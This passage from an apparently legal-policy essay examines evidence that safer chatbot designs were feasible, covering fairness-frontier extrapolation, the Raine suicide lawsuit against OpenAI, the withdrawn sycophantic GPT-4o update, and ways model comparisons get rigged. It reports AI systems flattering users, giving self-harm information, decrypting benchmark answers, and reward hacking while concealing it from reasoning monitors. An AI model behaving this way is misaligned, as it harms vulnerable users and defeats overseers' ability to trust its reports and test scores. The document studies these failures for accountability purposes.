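The last column shows that even a company that searched honestly, using random forests, would usually have rejected the model that turned out fairest. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish companies for having considered and rejected a better model. Black and colleagues would let claimants use a rejected model as evidence. The two positions are compatible if the court looks at what the company's tests showed when it chose. A developer that shelved a variant with clearly fewer dangerous replies has more to explain than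 one that chose between two variants with nearly equal results.

### Predicting a large model's frontier from small ones

All these searches require training models of roughly the same size as the one in dispute. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this. The claimant trains small models, works out how the Pareto frontier moves as models and datasets grow, and predicts the frontier at the defendant's scale. If the defendant's model is well short of the predicted frontier, a better one was probably possible.

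The method applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview someone. It measures unfairness as Δ, the difference between two groups' average predicted chance of selection. It measures performance as *loss*, a penalty for wrong predictions that grows with the model's confidence and is never negative. The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the defendant's training data, the number of weights in the contested model (*N*), and the number of examples it was trained on (*D*).

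1. Train several small models on the sample. Add a penalty for unfairness during training, and make it stronger for some models than for others.
2. Measure each model's loss and Δ on the test data, and keep the models on the frontier.
3. If the budget allows, repeat this with other model sizes and amounts of data.
4. Fit the formula below to the results.
5. Put the defendant's *N* and *D* into the formula, and compare its model with the predicted frontier.

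Suppose the defendant's model has a loss of 0.40 and a Δ of 0.20. If the formula predicts that a model of the same size, trained on as much data, could reach the same loss with a Δ of 0.12, the claimant has evidence of an alternative that is fairer by 0.08. The claimant can also use the formula to estimate the model size and amount of data needed to reach a given combination of loss and fairness.

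Slightly rearranged, the formula is

loss = *a* + *b*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β + *c* × *h*(*u*), with *u* = *s* − Δ

*h*(*u*) = −*t* log(1 − *u*) − (1 − *t*) log *u* + *t**u*/(2(1 − *u*)) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *u*)/(2*u*)

The seven constants to fit are *a*, *b*, *c*, *s*, *t*, α and β. The function *h* determines the shape of the frontier, meaning how much loss rises as the permitted unfairness falls. *N* and *D* appear only in terms added to *h*, so a larger model or dataset lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. A claimant can therefore learn the shape from small models and then only has to work out how far the curve drops.

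Cen and colleagues derive the formula as an upper limit on the frontier's loss, using a simplified account of how the data arise. They assume that group membership is unrelated to a person's other characteristics and shifts the chance of a good outcome in a simple way. They also assume that the best models miss the ideal prediction by the same amount at every balance of loss and fairness.

The team tested the formula on 10,000 artificial people, each described by 20 numbers, and deliberately broke the assumption about group membership. They trained 1,200 small networks, 300 at each of four sizes from 8,080 to 423,040 weights. The predicted curves followed the measured frontiers well but imperfectly. The team showed this in charts and did not give an average error. Several sets of constants fitted about equally well.

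The weakest part is the effect of data, because the team never varied the dataset size. Two of the published sets of constants describe the same experiment. For the largest network, with 10,000 examples and a Δ of 0.12, both give a loss of about 0.38. For a million examples, they give −0.11 and −0.97, which are both impossible. A claimant who used only one dataset size could not extrapolate to a defendant with far more data.

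Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because the best models a claimant finds are probably not the best possible, and because the formula is an upper limit. This holds for a frontier measured at one model size, but extrapolating to larger models can err in the claimant's favour. If the smallest models are badly trained, increasing size seems to help more than it does, and the predicted frontier for a large model is too good. In one version, a curve the team fitted to small networks predicted better results than its larger networks achieved. The team suspected it had not tuned the larger ones well, which is plausible, but a defendant would say the prediction was wrong.

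Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough. Fitting seven constants to seven results leaves no results to check the fit, so a claimant should train more models, including at least one larger model whose result the expert predicts in advance. Cen and colleagues also acknowledge that a court may want to see an actual alternative. If so, the prediction could still support a request for the defendant's data or model.

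### Whether the method carries over to language models

The terms for model size and data come from research showing that language models' errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as the models grow. A claimant could therefore use small models to estimate how much a pretraining filter would raise a large model's prediction error. This part of the method transfers best to large models, but it is also the least directly related to an injury.

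A hiring model causes harm through one kind of decision, which Δ summarises. A chatbot can encourage a delusion, recommend a dangerous dose or help with a crime, and each would need its own measure and curve. The derivation does not show that a frontier for dangerous medical advice would have the shape of *h*, or keep that shape as models grow. An expert could fit a curve to measured results, but would have no theory to support extending it beyond those results.

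The benefits are just as varied. In a discrimination case, the defendant has already said by the third step which business need its model serves, and the claimant can adopt that measure. A chatbot developer can name a dozen needs, and a handful of small models cannot map a frontier with a dimension for each. Prediction error cannot replace all of these measures, just as scores on general tests barely reflected the extra mistakes made by Ibrahim and colleagues' warm chatbots. Cen and colleagues leave the use of several measures to future work, and say they are unsure what to do when performance or fairness cannot be measured.

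Behaviour can also change with scale in ways that tests on small models miss. In the results that Canale cites, small models lost some ability when trained on human feedback, but larger ones improved. Extrapolating from the small models alone could have wrongly predicted a loss for the larger ones. If small models lack a skill, testing them cannot show at what size the skill appears or how a safety measure would affect it.

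The basic idea of multiplicity carries over. Fraser and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning can produce safer or less safe models depending on the random seed, so a developer can choose among them.

Extrapolation is most credible for a narrow claim about one safety measure. An expert could apply the same safety fine-tuning to open models of four or five sizes from one family, predict the result for the next size up, and test that prediction. If the measure halved dangerous replies at every size while its cost stayed level or fell, the developer would need a reason to think its own larger model was different.

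### Ways to get at the evidence

The routes open to an outsider differ in what they allow the outsider to do and to tell a court.

| Route | What an outsider can do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Openly released models | Retrain them, and add or remove safeguards | The defendant's data and methods |
| Paid access to the product | Count failures, and sometimes fine-tune | Weights, internal tests and withdrawn versions |
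| Court-ordered disclosure | Read test results and documents, and perhaps test saved versions | Experiments that nobody ran |
| Monitoring by agreement | Build alternatives with the company's data | Power to make the company adopt one |
| Evaluators inside the company | Examine internal systems and evidence | Freedom to publish all of it |

Most claimants will start with open models and paid access to proprietary ones, because neither requires permission beyond the terms of use. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned both open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and showed that the same change had similar effects in each. Such a result shows that a mechanism is general, but not how the defendant's own training produced the behaviour in the case.

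A claimant needs a court to get the defendant's own records. Cen and colleagues report that judges and defendants have been reluctant to share models and training data, which companies call trade secrets. Access is even harder when the model belongs to a company that is not a party to the case, as when an applicant sues an employer that bought its hiring software. It may help to ask only for the model's size, the amount of training data and a small sample of that data. These reveal much less than the weights do, and a judge may see them as a reasonable minimum.

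Since October 2026 a few outsiders have had much deeper access without a court order. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove sensitive information. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

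METR's first reports under these terms show how much a company can withhold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe in general terms what it had to leave out. Evaluators can still disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

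These two reports concern the risks of AI that speeds up AI research, so they are of little direct use to someone harmed by a chatbot. Evaluators with the same access could, in principle, compare a released model with safer variants the company had saved. But Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish, and a feasibility argument needs that kind of information to show what an alternative would have cost.

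Evaluators could do the calculation inside the company and publish only how far the released model falls short of the best known alternative. In a lawsuit, a developer who disputed that figure would know the inputs and could look for mistakes in them, but a claimant who disputed it would have to take it on trust or persuade a judge to order the inputs disclosed.

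## Feasibility evidence in the chatbot lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their lawyers could not build and test a safer version of the model he used, GPT-4o, because they did not have its weights or training data. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* instead compares GPT-4o with three things OpenAI had already built, written or published: ChatGPT's handling of copyrighted text, OpenAI's earlier rules on self-harm, and GPT-4o's own score on a different test.

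No court has yet decided whether the allegations in this complaint are true. The lawyers rely on both of California's tests for a design defect, so they do not strictly have to prove that a better design existed, but they still allege that safer alternatives were "both feasible and obvious".

### Safeguards that ChatGPT already had

ChatGPT refuses to reproduce the full text of a copyrighted book, and it once refused Adam's request to draw a public figure. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have ended his conversations about suicide in the same way. The refusals are good evidence that OpenAI knew how to make a model decline a whole category of request, but weaker evidence that it knew how to make one end a conversation. Neither refusal quoted in the complaint ended the conversation, and the refusal to draw included an offer to help with something else.

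Danger is also harder to recognise than a request for a whole book, because an ordinary-looking question may be dangerous only because of what the user wrote weeks earlier. The lawyers cite OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text and images for signs of self-harm. It flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, so a filter set to act at 90% would have had 23 chances to intervene. But the tool scored the last image he sent, which showed preparations for suicide, at 0%. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems produced such scores as he typed. If somebody calculated them afterwards, they are evidence of what a filter could have caught but not of what OpenAI knew.

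The complaint has no figure for how many other people the same filter would have interrupted. The lawyers say the tool is up to 99.8% accurate, but even at that rate, most of its alarms could be false if dangerous messages are rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million messages signal real danger, and the tool misclassifies 0.2% of both dangerous and harmless messages. It would catch 998 dangerous messages and flag 1,998 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A false alarm does little damage if the product responds by showing a helpline number, but more if the product shuts out someone writing about a friend's death.

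OpenAI could estimate this cost by running stored conversations through the tool and having clinicians label a sample of the alarms. The tool would probably add little computation, since Anthropic's newest weapons filter adds only about 1%, although a filter that has to process weeks of conversation would need more.

### The refusal rule that OpenAI replaced

OpenAI's 2022 guidelines called for a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", when a user requested content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. For mental health topics, the Model Spec told the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its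 list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. That section still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

The quoted text of the 2022 rule is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that Edelson PC describes. Someone who writes that they feel suicidal is not asking for content that promotes suicide. The guidelines also show how OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to behave, which may differ from how it behaved. The complaint does not include the share of such requests that the older models refused, or what happened to the people whose requests were refused. The old rule is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI had thought of the alternative, but it does not show how well the alternative worked.

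The lawyers offer one before-and-after comparison. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day in April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The lawyers attribute both increases to the February change. But his condition was getting worse over the same months, and OpenAI also updated the model in late March, so we can't tell from his history alone how much each of these contributed. OpenAI could get better evidence by comparing thousands of users' chats in the weeks before and after each change.

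The complaint is also inconsistent about when the refusal rule ended. Most of it gives May 2024, but the design-defect claim gives February 2025. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, so if the May 2024 date is right, he never used a version subject to the old rule.

The 2025 rules describe a different alternative, a model that keeps talking but never gives dangerous help. According to the lawyers, ChatGPT repeatedly gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods, which those rules forbade. A variant that followed these rules more reliably might be easier to defend in court than a return to the 2022 approach, because OpenAI could hardly claim not to want such a model. The dispute would then be about whether OpenAI knew how to make the model follow them through months of conversation.

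### One model, two tests

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published safety scores for GPT-4o, which measure the share of answers that were not unsafe. According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o scored 100% in single-prompt tests about instructions for self-harm, but 73.5% when the tests were longer conversations.

The lawyers attribute the difference to the length of the conversations. OpenAI itself has said that a model's safety training may "degrade" over a long exchange, which makes length a likely cause. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes the newer test as "more challenging" as well as longer, so length may explain only part of the drop. An evaluator could measure the effect of length by making the same dangerous request at the start of a conversation, after 20 messages and after 200.

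The two scores show that GPT-4o was riskier than the older test suggested. They also suggest that OpenAI could have discovered this before release, because writing longer test conversations requires no new technology. They do not show that a safer model was feasible, because both scores are for GPT-4o. To show feasibility, the family would need to point to a different model or variant that did better on the longer test and was available in time.

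### Whether ending the conversation would have helped

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, arguing that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused the harm (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It also told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to news reports summarised in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*).

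These replies are mostly about causation, but the 100 referrals also affect which alternative the family can propose. If the number is right, a variant that only mentioned a helpline more often would probably not have saved him. The family needs a variant that did something else, such as withholding the information, ending the conversation or alerting a person.

OpenAI's public reason for caution about cutting people off is that it might hurt them. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes the company's statement, made on the day of the lawsuit, that its top priority was to make sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse". The Model Spec's instruction to stay in the conversation fits that aim. Someone admitting to suicidal thoughts for the first time may take a flat refusal as rejection and not tell anyone else. In October 2025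 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another reason for loosening restrictions, saying they had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems.

An abrupt refusal could plausibly cause harm, but neither side has offered a measurement of that harm. Expert opinion does not clearly favour either design. The complaint cites an open letter in which clinicians recommended that, whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT say that it is not human and cannot give the support needed, and direct the user to someone they trust or to a crisis line. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) quotes Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. She praised GPT-5 for giving advice that fitted the person's symptoms instead of a generic suggestion to call a hotline. Neither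 the clinicians nor Vasan recommended an unexplained refusal.

A useful experiment would compare the released model with one variant that ends the conversation with a referral and another that refuses the dangerous part and keeps talking. Since researchers could not ethically assign people in danger to a design they expected to hurt them, clinicians could rate each variant's replies in simulated conversations, and OpenAI could check its records for how often people opened a crisis link after each kind of reply. The sample would have to include bereaved relatives, nurses and students, because a rule that ends every conversation about suicide affects them too.

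Even if abrupt refusal harms some people, that does not justify everything ChatGPT wrote to Adam, because staying in the conversation can help someone only if the replies are good. The complaint quotes replies that discouraged him from confiding in his mother and from leaving a sign for his family to find.

### The April 2025 update

Two weeks after Adam's death, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. This well-documented episode shows how a developer chooses between variants. Engineers had built many versions with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI narrowed them to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, then ran an A/B test, which assigned users different versions. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

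The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt wrong because it tried too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for *sycophancy* (flattery and excessive agreement), although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI finished releasing HH on 25 April, and users immediately complained about absurd flattery. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

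The published accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The channel's messages would show what OpenAI knew when it chose HH.

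The rejected candidates come close to proving that an alternative was feasible. They existed before the release, OpenAI had already paid for them, and they scored well on both intelligence and safety. But there is no evidence that they were less sycophantic than HH. Nobody tested them for sycophancy before the release, and they may have shared what made HH flatter people.

OpenAI blames a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company says it often tests such adjustments separately before combining them, so it may still have versions trained without the ratings. Running a current sycophancy test on those versions and on HH would be close to a safety ablation and would require no new training.

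OpenAI's return to an earlier version, called GG, shows that going back was quick and practical, but not that GG was safe. Altman had said that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too "sycophant-y", and GG, released in late March, was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Those are real benefits, but a court cannot weigh them without knowing how large they were and how much less the older version flattered people.

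The episode is of limited help to the Raines. Adam died before HH came out, and GG was presumably the default version during his last two weeks, so his parents' complaint is partly about the version OpenAI restored. The version before GG was not clearly safe for him either, because the complaint dates many of the dangerous replies to between January and mid-March. People harmed by their conversations with HH have a more direct comparison, but HH was in general use for only a few days.

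### Whether lost engagement is a lost benefit

OpenAI would have given up some use of its product if it had released a candidate that people returned to less often. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This measure is reasonable for a tool that people use to write code or plan meals. But it can go wrong, as it did with HH, which won the A/B test and then drew so many complaints in general use that OpenAI withdrew it.

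A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also shows that a rise in use cannot count as a benefit without further evidence. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it every day for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use hurt them, because lonely people may simply use a chatbot more.

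Some users lost something they valued when OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, people complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A court could count the lost companionship as a drawback for users if they can show that it helped them, but it could not count OpenAI's missed growth as one.

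### Safer successors and the timing problem

OpenAI's later models offer some evidence that a safer ChatGPT was feasible. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that, compared with the August version, the update reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80% and raised the share of acceptable answers on its mental health test from 27.3% to 92.6%. These figures don't show how much safer the update was than GPT-4o, the model Adam used.

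OpenAI has also reported different sizes for the improvement in different publications. The table gives the share of safe answers from the August and October versions, as OpenAI reported it first in October and later in the system card for the next model, GPT-5.1.

| Test | Reported in | August version | October version | Fall in unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for self-harm | October | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |
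| Instructions for self-harm | GPT-5.1 system card | 85.8% | 94.3% | 60% |
| Intention to self-harm | October | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Intention to self-harm | GPT-5.1 system card | 89.3% | 89.3% | None |

In one publication but not the other, the October update cuts failures on self-harm instructions by more than half, the threshold that matters for proving causation. OpenAI notes in later system cards that its results vary somewhat between evaluations. A party could therefore cite only the publication that supports its case.

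Even a large and consistent improvement in a later model would not by itself show that OpenAI could have built a safer model when it released GPT-4o, because the later model may depend on methods, data or discoveries that did not exist then. For example, OpenAI created the mental health test after it launched the August version, so its engineers could not have used that test when developing GPT-4o.

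One way to handle this is to ask which parts of the improvement depended on later knowledge. Recognizing the danger did not require later knowledge. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology years before the lawsuit and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI could also have consulted clinicians at any time, and it had been fine-tuning models on examples of good replies since InstructGPT. But GPT-5's greater general ability was not available for GPT-4o.

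An expert with access to GPT-4o's weights could fine-tune it on the October training examples to test how much the improvement depended on GPT-5's ability. If GPT-4o improved about as much as GPT-5 did, the newer model was not necessary for the improvement. The family would still have to show that a competent developer would have thought to write such examples in 2024.

The timing problem disappears if the safer model was on sale at the same time. In the GPT-5.1 system card, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored 97.9% for avoiding unsafe answers in the self-harm instructions category, against 85.8% for the default August version, which means it gave 85% fewer unsafe answers. Someone harmed by the default version that autumn could argue that OpenAI should have sent conversations about self-harm to the reasoning version, although this would have used more computing and slowed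 replies. Adam's parents cannot use this comparison, because GPT-5 came out four months after he died.

Newer models are not always safer. OpenAI later published scores on a standard self-harm test for four successive default models. They rose from 83.6% for GPT-5.1 to 93.6% for GPT-5.2, then fell to 88.4% for GPT-5.3 and 87.8% for GPT-5.5. These tests leave out safeguards outside the model, so the finished products may differ less. The early evidence on long conversations is also mixed. Vasan's team found that GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges, though OpenAI says it has since improved. Before GPT-5.3, the company introduced tests that simulate long conversations about self-harm, according to its system card for GPT-5.4.

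### What a jury may hear about later improvements

Separate rules limit when a jury can hear about a safer successor. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot prove negligence, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning by pointing to a measure taken after the injury that would have made it less likely. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging companies from fixing dangerous products. A judge may still admit the evidence for other purposes, including to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes its feasibility.

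A developer can therefore keep its later improvements away from the jury by conceding that they were possible, while still arguing that they were not worth their drawbacks. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer that argued this way had not disputed feasibility. OpenAI could concede that it knew how to make ChatGPT end conversations about suicide, but argue that ending them might do harm.

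California's rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, is narrower. It bars using later improvements to prove negligence or other blameworthy conduct, but does not mention product defects. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the section does not apply to strict liability claims. The case concerned a vehicle whose maker changed the metal in its gearbox after an accident. The Raines are suing for both strict liability and negligence, so a judge could let the jury consider GPT-5 on the first claim and tell it to ignore GPT-5 on the second.

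The choice of court can determine whether a later product update is admissible as evidence of a defect. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long use of ChatGPT. A case in California state court concerns her death, and a case in federal court concerns his. Both include strict liability claims. OpenAI's October 2025 update came after both deaths. The claimants in the state case could offer it as evidence of a defect, but Rule 407 would bar that use in the federal case.

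Both rules cover only measures taken after the injury. OpenAI withdrew HH after Adam's death, but someone injured that summer could cite the withdrawal because it came before their injury. Many courts also distinguish later repairs from later tests. The 73.5% score is a new measurement of the old model and did not make anyone safer, so the family has a good argument that neither rule excludes it.

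### Where the cases stand in December 2026

California's courts have combined the Raine case with lawsuits from several counties into one proceeding in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The lawsuits all claim that GPT-4o is a defective product. Some of the allegations, like those in *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, concern what changed when OpenAI upgraded the product. The *Shamblin* plaintiffs blame the upgrade to GPT-4o for the mental illness and suicide of a 23-year-old user, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

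A court could use the model that GPT-4o replaced as the alternative, but only if somebody tests both models on the same conversations.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four more private suits, filed in San Francisco on 14 October, which the lawyers expect to join the combined proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December.

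In some of the newer cases, which involve violence against others, the plaintiffs propose a different kind of alternative. Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the shooter's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this account, as OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports. If the allegation is true, OpenAI could have taken this precaution without changing the model. The downside would depend on how many harmless users OpenAI would report to the police under the same policy.

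State governments have sued too, mostly on other legal grounds. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI of deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits, which mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued on 16 November over the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

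A state that alleges deception has to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, but it does not have to identify a better design. It could use the gap between GPT-4o's two self-harm scores as evidence that the statements were misleading, without comparing GPT-4o with any other model. These suits may therefore make internal test results public without leading to a ruling on feasibility.

The court decisions reported so far concern earlier stages of the cases. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the case over Soelberg's suicide while the state case went ahead, according to the Daily Journal (2026). In a case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, a judge refused to dismiss claims against the company's founders, as Tech Justice Law reports. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would support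 it. In September OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In these decisions, the courts did not weigh measured evidence that a safer model was feasible, and no ruling that did so appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The San Francisco proceeding is the most likely place for such a ruling because many of its claims concern the same model. The lawyers can make one request on behalf of all the families for the candidate models OpenAI rejected, the versions it saved and the tests it ran on each.

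## How a comparison can be rigged, and how to prevent it

Nearly everyone who can afford to compare a released model with a safer variant has a stake in the result. A developer defending its release benefits if the added safety looks costly, while a claimant, a company selling safety filters, or a developer advertising its own safeguards benefits if it looks free. The same developer may want to show a low cost when announcing this year's model and a high cost in a lawsuit about last year's.

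People can get the result they want from a comparison without inventing any numbers. A comparison involves dozens of choices about training, test questions and reporting, and an expert can defend most of them individually.

| Choice | To make safety look costly | To make safety look free |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Tune the released model for months and the safer variant for a day | Compare the variant with a neglected baseline |
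| Usefulness test | Use requests that provoke needless refusals | Use questions so easy that both models get them right |
| Users | Report only the specialists who lose most | Leave the specialists out, or average over everyone |
| Safety test | Use attacks that the safety measure was never designed to stop | Reuse prompts from the variant's training |
| Reporting | Publish the variant that lost most | Publish the variant that lost least |

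### Weak baselines

A new method looks better if its competitor is badly tuned. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) tuned an older type of language model as thoroughly as newer designs, and the older type performed better. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found that 60 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method for solving equations of fluid flow had used a weak baseline, such as a slow method when a faster one was available.

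A company selling a safety filter could rig a comparison by testing a chatbot without its usual safeguards. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 10% of test prompts without those safeguards, 4% as sold, and 3% as sold with the new filter added. The filtered version gives 70% fewer dangerous answers than the chatbot without safeguards, but only 25% fewer than the product people use.

A developer defending its release can quote the 31-point loss that Huang and colleagues measured with one safety dataset, and leave out the far smaller losses that later teams measured with the same data. It can also use the same settings for the safer variant that its engineers spent months tuning for the released model, even if they suit the variant badly.

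Giving both models the same tuning budget from now on doesn't fully solve this, because the released model has already been tuned. It is fairer to start both from the same earlier checkpoint, or to count the past tuning as part of the released model's budget.

### Tests that hide a loss or create one

*EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, in which 29 had become poor at distinguishing the best models. Such benchmarks can hide a serious loss. Suppose 95% of the questions are easy for both models, and a safety measure makes the variant fail a fifth of the hard questions that the baseline solves. The score falls by at most 1 percentage point, but someone who uses the product only for hard problems like these loses a fifth of the correct answers the baseline would have given.

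A developer that wants to show a large loss can use a test set like OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that refuses 10% of those may refuse far fewer ordinary requests, but a court could easily mistake the 10% for the rate in daily use. Surveying only virologists similarly exaggerates how much a filter affects everyone else.

The baseline model can also inflate its usefulness score by cheating. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well a model finds obscure information on the web. In some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A variant that did not cheat would score lower, and the difference would look like lost ability even though the variant was just as useful to users.

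### Training towards the test

Singh and colleagues measured how much a score can rise when a developer trains on material resembling the test. They fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions. The model trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but improved little on other tasks.

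LMArena, the company that runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not apply to the live votes. The objection is fair, but many safety comparisons also use fixed questions and AI judges, so they are open to the same problem.

An evaluator can guard against this by holding some questions back, as Tice and colleagues did. But that does not help if the training changes only the behaviour that the evaluator can observe. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described such a case at Google involving *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work otherwise. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty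 for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. But features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

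Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start, and that the 26% rise was in the number of shortcuts. It would then have taken 126 in a similar period at the end, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. An evaluator who only searched the reasoning for talk of hacking would have reported a 61% improvement.

In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere. Since the penalty was an accident, a developer could sincerely present such a variant as safer. To catch the problem, an evaluator has to check what the model did, for instance by running its code on new inputs.

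### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena shows a visitor two anonymous answers to a prompt, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. Companies could test unreleased models there, and the site published scores only for the models they later released. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

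To see how much a company could gain, the team entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary chance. This is true, but a company that enters many variants and keeps the best score is exploiting chance. LMArena's stronger reply was that the advantage fades as people cast new votes. It estimated that, with 50 variants, an advantage of about 11 points would remain after 3,000 votes. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena also planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes after release.

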